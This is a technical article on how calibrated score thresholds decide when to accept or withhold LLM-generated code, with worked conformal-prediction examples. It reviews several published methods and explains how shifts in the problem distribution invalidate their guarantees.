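# Keeping calibrated acceptance thresholds valid when code generation problems change

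## Accepting generated code by a calibrated score

A language model will write a program for almost any request, and some of these programs contain errors that a quick reading will not reveal. One safeguard is to score each program, accept it if the score is high enough, and otherwise withhold it and pass the problem to a person or a slower method. To calibrate the threshold, an operator takes problems whose answers tests can check, measures how the score relates to correctness on them, and sets the threshold so that a stated error rate should hold on later problems. Conformal prediction and related methods, which provide the theory for this step, assume almost nothing about the model, but they do assume that later problems resemble the ones used for calibration. In software work this often stops being true because users bring different tasks, tasks get harder, and libraries change.

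### The parts of the decision

The generator is the language model together with its prompt and sampling settings, so a new prompt makes a new generator. It writes a program, and the system computes a score that should be higher when the code is more likely to be correct. The score may come from the probabilities the model assigned to its own output, or from agreement among several attempts. For example, *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) samples many programs for one task, runs them all on test inputs the model wrote, and treats a large group of programs with identical outputs as a good sign.

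The system accepts generated code if its score is at or above the acceptance threshold and abstains otherwise. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) describes such a policy, in which the model withholds an answer if its estimated correctness falls below a preset level. The operator cannot tell from the preset level alone what error rate will follow, and so needs a calibration set of held-out problems with tested outcomes to set the threshold.

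The outcomes come from trusted tests, whose verdicts are by convention treated as the truth about whether a program is correct. Any error rate in this field is therefore a rate of failing particular tests. A small test suite can pass incorrect programs, and MBPP, one of the two benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues use, has three test cases per problem. Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, cite earlier work in which measured pass rates fell once the test suites grew. They generate many more tests by fuzzing (running code on automatically varied inputs) and count a program as correct if its chance of passing a generated test is above a chosen level, which need not be 100%.

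The acceptance rate is the share of problems on which the system accepts code. It should be reported with every error rate, because a system that accepts nothing makes no errors.

### A threshold from ranks

The simplest calibrated threshold comes from split conformal prediction. It is called "split" because the calibration problems are separate from the model's training data. The method produces a prediction set, which is a set of candidate programs for one problem. Its guarantee concerns coverage, the probability that the set contains a correct program.

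Suppose that each of n calibration problems comes with one reference program that passes the trusted tests. Compute the score of each reference program and sort the n scores from highest to lowest. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and take as threshold the score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new problem, the prediction set consists of every program whose score is at or above the threshold. (Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, use scores that are large when the fit is bad, so they count from the smallest upward. The rule is the same.)

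The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The new problem also has a reference program, though nobody knows it yet. We add its score to the n calibration scores and assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal. If the new problem is like the others, its reference program's score is equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks. The prediction set contains the reference program exactly when at most k − 1 calibration scores exceed its score, which means it ranks in the top k. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k was rounded up. Without ties, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the set contains the reference program only slightly more often than required. Any other correct programs for the problem can only raise the chance that the set contains a correct one.

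In an example with nine calibration problems, the reference programs score 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.73, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.31, and α is 20%. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, and the threshold is the eighth score from the top, 0.52. The nine scores divide the scale into ten gaps, one above 0.95, one below 0.31 and eight between neighbours. The new reference score falls into each gap with probability one tenth, and eight of the ten gaps lie above 0.52, so coverage is 80%.

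With α at 10%, the rank becomes 9 and the threshold drops to 0.31. With α at 5%, the formula gives rank ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there are only nine scores. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calls a pair of n and α feasible only if the rank does not exceed n. When the rank exceeds n, the guarantee still holds, but only because the set contains every possible program. A miss rate of 5% is feasible only with at least 19 calibration problems.

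The guarantee does not depend on a good model or a good score. Angelopoulos and Bates stress that it holds even if the score is random noise, but the sets are then useless because they must be huge to reach their coverage.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and new problems would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from one finite pool, which are not independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a small example that fits neither case. Two yes-or-no outcomes take the values (0,0) and (1,1) with probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) with probability 3/8 each. The outcomes are dependent, but swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so a rank argument still applies. With generated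 code, an operator can break exchangeability before deployment. If the generator was trained on the calibration problems, or if someone tuned the score on them, those problems will look easier than new ones, and a new problem's score will tend to rank low.

### Coverage, joint errors and errors among accepted code

An operator who wants to run accepted code unattended needs more than a coverage guarantee. A set of forty programs satisfies that guarantee if one of them is correct, but the operator still doesn't know which one to run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM-based Code Generation* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes such sets usable for programmers by removing the uncertain parts of a generated program. The set contains every program that can be made by filling the holes, and the guarantee is that at least one of these is correct. This helps a person who finishes the code by hand,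 but an automatic pipeline cannot run a program with holes.

For the decision to accept or withhold a single program, two other quantities matter, and they are easy to mix up. The joint probability of accepting wrong code counts wrong acceptances as a share of all problems. The error rate among accepted code counts them as a share of acceptances only; papers call it selective risk or false discovery rate. A simple identity connects them:

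joint probability = acceptance rate × error rate among accepted code.

Suppose the limit is 5% and the system accepts code on 100 of 1,000 new problems, with 40 of the accepted programs wrong. The joint probability that a program is accepted and wrong is 40/1,000, or 4%, which is within the limit. But the error rate among accepted programs is 40/100, or 40%, and that is the rate a developer who merges them encounters. The 900 abstentions lower the joint probability without making the accepted code more reliable.

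Zhou and colleagues define a task's risk as zero if the system refuses it and, if the system admits it, as the probability that k randomly drawn programs are all incorrect. Their procedure keeps the average of this risk over all tasks below a tolerance. They describe the result as a limit on the risk "once the code generation task is admitted", but the average is a joint measure of admission and failure, so limiting it does not set the same limit for admitted tasks. With a tolerance of 0.2 and one task in four admitted, admitted tasks could fail 80% of the time and the average would still be 0.2. Jeong and colleagues instead limit the probability that the code is wrong given that the system did not abstain, and they report the acceptance rate separately as selection efficiency.

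False positive rates can be misread in a similar way. The term usually means the share of wrong programs that get accepted. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* reports a false positive rate of 0.02% for its policy. A low rate is good, but it does not determine the error rate among accepted programs. If 900 of 1,000 programs are wrong and the system accepts 1% of those and 10% of the correct ones, it accepts 9 wrong programs and 10 correct ones.

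The joint probability is also much easier to control. Raising the threshold can only remove programs from the accepted pile, so the number of wrong acceptances never goes up. For such errors, Angelopoulos and Bates give a rule almost as short as the rank rule, which is to choose a threshold at which wrong acceptances make up at most α − (1 − α)/n of the calibration set. With n = 1,000 and α = 5%, this allows 49 wrong acceptances. The error rate among accepted code, however, can go up when the threshold is raised. If the highest-scoring program is wrong and the next three are correct, a threshold that admits all four has an error rate of 25%, and one that admits only the top program has an error rate of 100%. Controlling this rate takes a statistical test at each candidate threshold, and the published methods for code differ largely in how they arrange those tests.

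### Guarantees on average and guarantees for most calibration sets

The rank proof averages over the random draw of both the new problem and the calibration set. An operator, however, draws one calibration set and then uses its threshold for months, and that draw may be unlucky. In the example with nine problems, the nine reference programs might all have scored high by chance. The threshold would then be too high, and the sets would miss more often than they should.

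For independent draws and scores without ties, the true coverage over repeated calibration draws exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is α(n + 1) rounded down. For n = 9 and α = 20%, this is Beta(8, 2). Its mean is 80%, as the theorem requires, but about 44% of calibration draws leave the true coverage below 80%, and roughly one in five leaves it below 70%. Larger calibration sets narrow the spread. With 1,000 calibration problems and α = 10%, Angelopoulos and Bates find coverage typically between 88% and 92%, and they suggest that about 1,000 problems are enough for most purposes.

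A stronger guarantee requires the true error rate to stay within α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, where the operator chooses δ, say 10%. This calls for a more cautious threshold. With nine problems, the most cautious usable threshold is the lowest score, 0.31, and even then the probability that true coverage reaches 80% is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. With eleven problems, again using the lowest score, that probability is about 91%. The extra caution shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows.

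Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability is not enough for this stronger guarantee, because the distribution of scores in the calibration set must approach the true distribution as the set grows. Independent draws from one source ensure that it does. Jeong and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues all state their guarantees for code in the 1 − δ form, so they all rely on independent draws.

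Only calibration problems whose generated code is accepted help estimate the error rate among accepted code, so a set of 1,000 problems with an acceptance rate of 10% gives 100 useful outcomes.

Both kinds of guarantee are averages over problems. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with sets that always cover people in one group and never cover those in another. If the second group makes up a tenth of the population, overall coverage is still 90%. The guarantees allow the same to happen with types of programming task.

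### How new problems can differ from calibration problems

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution behind the calibration set and the distribution in use. Drift is shift that develops over time. In either case, the new score may no longer be equally likely to take every rank, so the proof no longer holds. The severity of the problem and the possible fixes depend on what has stayed the same.

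Under covariate shift, the mix of problems changes, but the chance of correct code on any given problem does not. For example, a team might calibrate on short algorithm exercises, and a few months later half of the requests might concern plotting and data cleaning. Angelopoulos and Bates give a medical example of a system calibrated on equal numbers of infant and adult scans, then used in a clinic where 95% of patients are adults.

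Under label shift, the share of correct programs changes, but the distribution of scores among correct programs stays the same, as does the distribution among incorrect ones. For example, tasks might get harder, so that a generator that used to solve 80% of problems now solves 50%. Assuming that the score distributions stay the same is a strong assumption, because the generator may also be less confident in the programs it gets right when tasks are harder. If the assumption holds, the probability that a program with a given score is correct changes predictably. Suppose a score of 0.7 is twice as common among correct programs as among incorrect ones. When 80% of all programs are correct, the odds that a program with that score is correct are 4 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. When 50% are correct, the odds are 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

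Concept shift is a change in the chance that code is correct for the same problem or the same score. For example, suppose a library release renames a function. The generator, which learned the old name, writes the same program as before and the system gives it the same score, but the program now fails the trusted tests. Replacing the generator's model has a similar effect even if the users and their problems stay the same, because the two models will succeed on different problems.

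The three types of shift overlap. Label shift also changes the chance that code with a given score is correct, as the calculation above shows. A new mix of problems can do the same if two types of task get the same score but have different chances of success. Such a change may be a covariate shift when the problems themselves are considered, but a concept shift when only the scores are.

### A running example

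An invented system illustrates the effects of shift. Its calibration set has 1,000 problems, of which 900 are purely algorithmic and 100 require a call to an external library. The threshold accepts half of the programs of each kind. Of the accepted programs, 2% of the algorithmic ones and 30% of the library ones are wrong. The library error rate may be higher because the generator produces nonexistent function names with some confidence.

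| Kind of problem | Problems | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 900 | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| Library-calling | 100 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 24 | 4.8% |

The acceptance rate is 50%, the joint probability of accepting wrong code is 2.4%, and the error rate among accepted code is 4.8%, just inside a limit of 5%. However, 24 failures in 500 would not be enough to guarantee the 5% limit with confidence 1 − δ, because at δ = 10% the standard binomial upper bound on the true rate is about 6.3%. This example therefore avoids sampling error by treating 2% and 30% as the true error rates for the two kinds of problem.

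The overall 4.8% is then the average of 2% and 30%, weighted by the nine-to-one ratio of the two kinds of problem in the calibration set.

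## How thresholds with guarantees are set for generated code

In the running example, a measured error rate of 4.8% was too high to guarantee a limit of 5%. Any method for setting a threshold on generated code has to use the error rate on the calibration set to derive a limit that will hold for later problems. The published methods use similar statistics to do this but differ much more in what they count as an error, and a user who relies on the guarantee needs to know that definition.

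### One threshold and many thresholds

Suppose a single threshold, fixed in advance, accepts m of the calibration programs, and k of these are wrong. The binomial upper bound is the largest true error rate at which k or fewer errors among m programs would still occur with probability at least δ. With δ at 10%, the bound is at or above the true rate in at least 90% of calibration draws. In the running example, 24 errors in 500 gave a bound of 6.3%. To keep the bound under 5%, the operator can allow at most 18 errors in 500, a measured rate of 3.6%.

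The same calculation works as a test of the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds the limit. The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true rate equaled the limit. If the p-value is at most δ, the operator rejects the hypothesis and may use the threshold.

The operator does not know the right threshold beforehand and tries many. Suppose 50 thresholds all have true error rates just above the limit. Each passes its test with a probability near 10%, but the chance that at least one passes can be far higher, and the operator would then choose a threshold whose error rate is above the limit.

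Learn Then Test, a framework that Angelopoulos, Bates, Candès, Jordan and Lei published in 2025, solves this problem. The operator lists candidate thresholds and chooses a risk, which can be almost any error measure averaged over problems. The calibration set is used to compute a p-value for each candidate, testing the hypothesis that its risk is above the limit. A correction for multiple testing then keeps the probability of passing any threshold whose risk is above the limit (the family-wise error rate) at or below δ. Every threshold that passes is therefore within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, and the operator can pick the one that withholds the least code. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything.

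How strict each test must be depends on the correction for testing multiple candidate thresholds. Bonferroni's method divides δ by the number of candidates, so with 50 candidates and a δ of 10%, each p-value must be at most 0.2%. Fixed-sequence testing misses fewer good thresholds if the operator has a fair idea of which candidates are safest. It starts with the safest, tests each one at the full 10%, and stops at the first failure. A bad threshold can pass only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, which has a probability of at most 10%.

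Learn Then Test does not require the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold increases. It therefore suits the error rate among accepted code, which can rise or fall as the threshold increases. But its p-values are valid only if the calibration problems are drawn independently from the same source as the new ones.

### Prediction sets made of partial programs

*PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (Khakhar, Mell and Bastani, 2023) introduced the first of these methods for code, before the use of Learn Then Test. Xu and colleagues took it as their starting point. The method works on a program's abstract syntax tree. Each node in the tree is a construct, such as a loop, a function call or a variable, and its children are the parts of that construct. The method removes nodes the model was uncertain about, which leaves a partial program. A correct program is in the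 partial program's prediction set if it contains all the remaining nodes and edges.

The score comes from the model's probabilities. A node's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of its probability given the nodes above it, and the threshold caps the total uncertainty of the nodes that are kept. Suppose a program has ten nodes with a probability of 95% each and one leaf with a probability of 30%. The ten nodes contribute 0.51 and the leaf 1.20, for a total of about 1.7. The whole program fits under a cap of 2, but a cap of 1 requires removing the leaf. This leaves a hole in the program, and the set then contains every program that fills it.

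The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration problems, the sets contain the reference program for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new problems. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where δ corresponds to "probably" and ε to "approximately". The calibration problems must be drawn independently from one source. The method also imposes two conditions that Xu and colleagues regard as its main weaknesses.

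One condition is that the sets are nested, meaning that raising the cap can only shrink a set. The miss rate then never falls as the cap rises, so calibration needs no correction for multiple testing. But nesting restricts which nodes the method may remove. A node kept at a low cap must be kept at every higher cap, even where removing it would have preserved more of the surrounding code. The other condition is that each problem has a single correct answer. Most programming tasks have many, and calibration counts a miss when a set contains a correct program but not the reference program. The calibrated sets therefore have larger holes than they need.

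Xu and colleagues drop both conditions in their method, RisCoSet. For each calibration task, they sample 20 more programs by default, run the tests, and keep the correct programs as additional answers. At each possible cap, in steps of 0.02, a constraint solver finds the partial program that removes the fewest nodes. Removing a node also removes everything below it, and by default the partial program can have only one hole. A task counts as a miss if the resulting set contains none of the known correct programs. Learn Then Test checks the miss rate at each cap, starting with the lowest caps, which are the safest because they remove the most code. RisCoSet uses the highest cap that passes. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration draw, at most a share α of new tasks will get a set without a correct program. This guarantee still depends on independent draws from one source, but the sets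 no longer have to be nested.

Their p-value is the binomial probability from above multiplied by e, about 2.72. A factor like this is useful for losses that can take any value between 0 and 1. Here every task is either a hit or a miss, so the binomial probability alone would be a valid p-value, as their proof shows. The guarantee still holds with the factor, but the test is stricter than necessary. With 250 calibration tasks and both α and δ at 10%, the factor lowers the number of permitted misses from 18 to 16.

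The experiments used three open models from before 2025 and three Python benchmarks, each randomly split in half 100 times. At a tolerated miss rate of 15%, RisCoSet removed 24.5% less code on MBPP than the better of two competitors (the 2023 method and a greedy version of it), and 20.3% less on APPS, a larger benchmark. Much of the improvement comes from the additional correct programs. The method removed more code with only one extra sample per task, and the gains shrank beyond five samples. Allowing two or more holes also led to more removal, perhaps because scattered holes can leave errors between them.

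With a tolerated miss rate of 10% on MBPP, fixed-sequence testing gave a mean coverage of 92.1% but removed 82.3% of the syntax tree's nodes, while Bonferroni's correction removed 87.9%. A partial program with so much removed may satisfy the guarantee but be of little use to a programmer.

### Accepting calibration programs without a test

Testing twenty or more extra programs for each of several hundred tasks requires many runs. For operators who cannot do that many, Xu and colleagues propose using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. Low perplexity means high confidence. Their method counts programs with a perplexity below a cutoff as correct without testing them, and tests the rest as usual.

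To set the cutoff, the operator tests a random sample from the pool of generated programs. For each possible cutoff, the operator uses the sample to estimate the share of the whole pool that is both below the cutoff and wrong, then adds a safety margin to get an upper bound on that share. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray from its expected value. The operator chooses the highest cutoff at which the upper bound is no more than a tolerated label error ε. With 2,000 draws and a failure probability of 1%, the margin is about 3.6 percentage points, so a tolerance of 5% allows a measured error of only 1.4%.

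The shortcut weakens the guarantee. The limit on the miss rate rises from α to α + ε(1 − α), so with both at 10% it becomes 19%. Xu and colleagues measured the effect on MBPP with α at 10% and 80 extra samples per task:

| Tolerated label error | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Nodes removed | Programs left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 85.5% | 88.5% | 71.8% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 81.0% | 82.9% | 50.6% | 29.4% |
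| 20% | 72.0% | 74.1% | 27.8% | 57.6% |
| 30% | 63.0% | 66.5% | 3.4% | 84.4% |

The drop in removed nodes comes from bad labels and is not an improvement. As more wrong programs are labeled correct in the calibration set, the prediction sets are more likely to include a program labeled correct, so calibration removes fewer nodes. In the last row, the programs are almost complete, but a third of the prediction sets contain no working program.

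The proof of the weaker guarantee has gaps, although measured coverage stayed above the target throughout. The proof assumes that each correct program for a task falls into the prediction set independently and with equal probability. But correct solutions to the same task often share most of their structure, so they will tend to fall inside or outside the set together. In the proof, ε also limits the share of wrong programs among those labelled correct, whereas the procedure limits their share of the whole pool. If 400 of 1,000 programs are labelled correct and 100 of these are wrong, the wrong programs make up 10% of the pool but 25% of those labelled correct. This again confuses a joint rate with a conditional one, this time within the calibration set. An operator who uses the shortcut would benefit from measuring coverage on a separate set of fully tested problems.

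### A limit on errors among accepted programs

Jeong and colleagues decide whether to accept a single program, as in the running example, rather than build a prediction set. They control the error rate among accepted code.

The default score is the average log-probability per token, which measures how confidently the model wrote the program. In one example, GPT-4o had to find which zero in a list of zeros and ones should be changed to a one to create the longest run of ones, and to return the last such position if there was a tie. The generated program used a strict inequality where the tie rule needed a non-strict one, and on one input it returned 2 instead of 14. The program had a low score, so the system withheld it.

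The method labels the calibration programs by fuzzing each problem's reference solution and recording the outputs, which gave at least 600 input-output pairs per problem. New problems in deployment usually have no reference solution, so the procedure works for calibration but generally can't be used to check incoming code.

Jeong and colleagues define correctness as α-code entailment, which requires a program to pass a randomly drawn test with probability at least 1 − α. Here α is an allowance for failed tests, not the tolerated error rate that the letter stands for elsewhere. At the default α of 0.35, a program counts as correct if it is expected to pass at least 65% of tests.

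Because nobody can run every possible test, the label depends on a binomial lower bound on the pass rate. The algorithm draws tests one at a time until this bound reaches 65% or it has run 150 tests. At the default error level of 5%, seven straight passes are enough, because a program with a 65% pass rate would pass seven in a row only 4.9% of the time. A program needs 29 straight passes if the allowed failure rate is 10%, and 59 if it is 5%. With at most 150 tests, even a perfect program cannot get the label if the allowed failure rate is much below 2%.

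The algorithm sorts the calibration programs by score and tries the middle score as a threshold. It counts the programs at or above the threshold that lack the label "correct" and computes the binomial upper bound on their share. It then adds 5 percentage points to allow for programs wrongly labeled "correct". If the total is within the limit, it tries a lower threshold to accept more code; otherwise, it tries a higher one. Halving the range each time takes about log₂ n steps for n calibration problems, and the algorithm divides δ by that number. For 6,700 problems, the search takes 13 steps, so with δ at 10%, each bound must hold with about 99.2% confidence.

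The algorithm returns a threshold and a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the true error rate among accepted code does not exceed the bound. If the search finds a suitable threshold, the bound is within the operator's limit. Otherwise, the algorithm still returns a threshold, but with a bound above the limit, so the operator has to check the bound as well as the threshold. This happened with CodeLlama 13B, a 2023 model whose score separated correct from incorrect programs too poorly. The theorem assumes independent draws from one distribution, which, as Jeong and colleagues acknowledge, "limits its applicability in distribution-shifting environments".

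The algorithm also doesn't match the proof. The proof treats the number of tests per program as fixed, but the algorithm stops as soon as the results look good enough, which gives a bad program repeated chances to earn the label. A program with a pass rate just under 65% has a 4.9% chance of a wrong label after seven tests, but about an 8.7% chance of earning the label at some point in the first 16 tests. This probably does little harm in practice, since it mostly affects programs with pass rates close to the threshold, and the 5-point addition is generous because only wrong programs can receive a wrong label. Using a fixed number of tests per program would remove the problem.

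The experiments repeat the procedure on 50 random splits of each benchmark, with 80% of the problems for calibration and 20% for testing. On APPS-f, the version of APPS with fuzzed tests, GPT-4o had an error rate of 0.431 without selection. With an error limit of 0.3 and δ at 10%, selection reduced the error rate to 0.224 at an acceptance rate of 0.337. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these numbers show how the method behaves but can't be used to predict results for current generators.

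The error rate was 0.224, below the limit of 0.3. Five percentage points of the difference are the reserve for wrong labels, and roughly two more are the binomial margin, given that about a third of some 6,700 calibration problems produced accepted code. A variant without the reserve accepted more problems (0.463 of them) at a mean error rate of 0.280. However, its error rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.020, and Jeong and colleagues found that it does not reliably stay within the limit.

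The size of the calibration set also matters. HumanEval-f leaves only about 130 problems for calibration. GPT-4o's error rate there was 0.207 without selection, already below the limit of 0.3, yet its acceptance rate averaged 0.164, with a standard deviation of 0.118. The calibration set was too small to show that most of the withheld code was correct.

A more recent model, DeepSeek-R1 from 2025, shows how the acceptance rate responds to the limit. Without selection its error rate was 0.234.

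| Limit on the error rate | Measured error rate | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.233 | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 0.183 | 0.778 |
| 0.20 | 0.132 | 0.515 |
| 0.15 | 0.043 | 0.076 |

A limit of 0.30 hardly constrains this model. Lowering the limit from 0.20 to 0.15 reduces the share of code the system accepts from half to almost none. A team might want a limit of 0.05 or less before it merges code without review, but the system cannot meet such a limit here because the reserve for wrong labels alone uses up 0.05.

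All of these error rates use the allowance of 0.35. With the default settings, the guarantee is that, with 90% confidence, at most 30% of accepted programs fail more than 35% of their tests. In a separate count of GPT-4o's programs without selection, 48.3% were correct when a program had to pass all tests, including the fuzzed ones, and 57.7% were correct with an allowance of 0.3. So about one in six of the programs that counted as correct under the looser rule failed at least one test. An operator who needs code that passes every test would need a much smaller allowance and additional tests, and can expect to accept fewer programs.

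### Refusing whole tasks

Zhou and colleagues ask a different question with their method, CodeRefuser: should the model attempt this task at all? They measure a task's difficulty by H@k, the probability that k randomly drawn programs are all wrong. If n sampled programs for a calibration task include c correct ones, then

H@k = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula counts the selections of k programs that contain no correct one and divides by the number of all selections.

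The defaults are k = 3 and a tolerance of 0.2, with 64 programs sampled per task. If 16 of the 64 are correct, H@3 is 17,296/41,664, or about 0.42, which exceeds the tolerance, so the task is too hard. With 27 correct programs, H@3 falls to 0.19 and the task is acceptable, although a single program drawn at random would still be wrong 58% of the time. H@3 therefore suits a user who can try three programs and recognise the right one, but it greatly understates the risk for a pipeline that runs only one.

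A new task has no trusted tests, so the score is based on how much 64 programs agree on 64 test cases that the model wrote. Programs with identical outputs on all tests form a cluster. One version of the score is the share of programs in the largest cluster, which is 0.75 if the clusters contain 48, 10 and 6 programs. When many programs make the same mistake, they also form a large cluster. No agreement score can detect this, and the operator can learn how often it happens only from the calibration set.

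The other version is semantic entropy, which is low when the programs concentrate in few clusters and high when they spread out. Zhou and colleagues replace the usual weighted sum with a plain average of −log(share) over the clusters, which can reverse how two sets of programs rank. The clusters of 48, 10 and 6 have an entropy of 0.73, below the 1.39 of four equal clusters, but the plain average gives them 1.50, so they look less certain than the four equal clusters. Calibration still preserves the guarantee because Learn Then Test works with any score, so a worse score only leads to more refusals.

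The generated tests need filtering before the method can work. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a task to compute the n-th Fibonacci number and a test with a negative n, which the task does not cover. One correct program raises an error, another returns 0 and a third recurses forever, so the test puts them in three different clusters. The system therefore drops any test on which too many programs crash. It then ranks the remaining tests by how widely the outputs scatter and drops the worst, up to a fixed share. The share is capped because scattered outputs can also mean that the model does not understand the task, and removing those tests would make it look more consistent than it is. The filter improved the results in most comparisons. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, the share of refusals that were justified rose from 44% to 73% when the score was the size of the largest cluster.

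Learn Then Test sets the filter and score cutoffs together. A combination of cutoffs passes if the test shows that the average risk, counting refused tasks as zero, is within the tolerance α. This guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the average of (admitted × H@k) over all future tasks is at most α.

The limit for admitted tasks alone is looser, and equals the tolerance divided by the share of tasks admitted. When Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, CodeRefuser needed to refuse about 30% of tasks to meet a tolerance of 0.2, so the limit on the average H@3 among the rest was 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. With perplexity as the score, the system had to refuse more than 80% of tasks. The limit is then 0.2 divided by less than 0.2, which is more than 1, so the guarantee does not constrain the admitted tasks.

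Zhou and colleagues present a guarantee that, for any task from the test set, the system either abstains or has H@k below α, with confidence 1 − δ. Controlling the average H@k cannot guarantee this for each task. If four-fifths of tasks are certain to succeed and one-fifth are certain to fail, a system that admits every task has an average H@k of 0.2 and meets a tolerance of α = 0.2. The confidence level does not help, because it describes how often a calibration draw leads to a valid threshold, not how many tasks are safe.

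Their main measure of success is precision, the share of refused tasks that really were too hard. On this measure CodeRefuser beat the best competing method by 26.5 percentage points on average, with models from before 2025. Zhou and colleagues avoid recall, the share of too-hard tasks that the system refuses, on the grounds that refusing nearly everything makes it high. But tasks that were too hard and got through are exactly what a user of admitted tasks has to worry about. Recall can be worked out from the precision and F1 scores they report. For Qwen2.5-Coder on HumanEval, with filtering and the largest-cluster score, it comes to about 43%, so more than half of the tasks beyond the tolerance got through. For DeepSeek-Coder it is about 68%. (The underlying scores are averages of three runs, so both figures are approximate.)

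The guarantee again depends on independent draws from one distribution. Zhou and colleagues write that a shift in that distribution "could introduce bias and weaken the risk control guarantees in practice", but they cite an experiment across two benchmarks as evidence that the thresholds transfer.

### Working code and secure code

All of these methods use functional tests to determine what counts as an error. A program that pastes user input directly into a database query can pass every such test and still let an attacker read the whole database. If this program is labeled correct in the calibration set, similar programs that the threshold accepts will not count as errors either, so a 5% limit on errors does not limit the share of accepted programs that an attacker could exploit.

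Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, examined how well models can judge the security of their own code. They had three models write 36,000 programs for 100 security-critical Python tasks and ran functional tests and attacks on each program. A program counted as secure only if it passed all functional tests and no attack succeeded. The share of secure programs was between 16% and 17% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and between 5% and 7% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. These rates do not show how common vulnerabilities are, because a program that failed a functional test also counted as not secure.

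Their results for token probabilities matter for selective generation, because its default score is also based on token probabilities. At a sampling temperature of zero, every program from Gemini-2.0-Flash that failed the definition had a token-based confidence of at least 0.8, so a threshold of 0.8 would have withheld none of them. A higher threshold might do better, since a score only has to rank programs well and need not be accurate as a probability. The same applies to confidence that a model states in words. Qwen3-Coder-Next's stated confidence that its code worked was off by about 77 percentage points on average, which is too inaccurate to use as a probability but could still work as a score.

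To limit insecure code with any of the methods above, an operator would have to label the calibration programs by running attacks as well as functional tests. The mathematics stays the same. But when only one program in six passes both, a threshold can qualify only if the score reliably picks out those programs and the few programs accepted at that threshold provide enough test results to show this.

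## How a change in the problems breaks the guarantee

Every method in the previous section sets a threshold using calibration problems and applies it to later ones. If the later problems come from a different distribution, the threshold is still correct for the calibration set, but it no longer guarantees the stated error rate on the later problems.

### The step of the proof that fails

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) separates the rank proof into two steps. Both steps use a single list of the n calibration scores and the new score, in which a problem is "strange" if its reference program ranks below the top k. The first step shows by counting that at most α(n + 1) of the n + 1 problems can be strange. The second step uses the fact that the new problem is as likely to be strange as any calibration problem, so its probability of being strange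 is at most α. The prediction set misses the reference program exactly when the new problem is strange.

The count is correct for any list of n + 1 numbers, so a shift does not affect it. Only the second step needs exchangeability. Clarke and Stellato (2026) use a similar argument in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* to decide when an optimisation solver may stop. Their proof also uses exchangeability in only one equality, which gives every rank the same probability.

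In the earlier example with nine calibration problems, the threshold of 0.52 gave 80% coverage. If users now bring harder tasks, and half of the reference programs for these tasks score below 0.52, coverage drops to 50%. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) expresses coverage after a shift as the new distribution of reference scores evaluated at the old threshold.

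The system's output doesn't show that the guarantee has failed, because the system computes a score and compares it with the threshold without using a trusted test. Even a score based on agreement gives no reliable warning. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports that agreement among one model's samples tends to miss incorrect programs that the model is confident in.

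The output can even look better while coverage falls. Barber and colleagues applied conformal prediction with a 90% target to two and a half years of Australian electricity data. Coverage was 85.2%, and the prediction intervals averaged 0.565 wide. When they shuffled the same data, which makes it exchangeable, coverage was 89.9% and the average width was 0.639. A user who never saw the outcomes would probably have taken the narrower intervals for more precise predictions, even though they missed too often.

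### The running example after a shift

With nine algorithmic problems to every library problem, the running example had an error rate among accepted code of

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

Suppose that a few months later half of the problems call a library. The error rate is now

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

| Kind of problem | Problems | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | Error rate among accepted |
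|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 500 | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| Library-calling | 500 | 250 | 75 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 16% |

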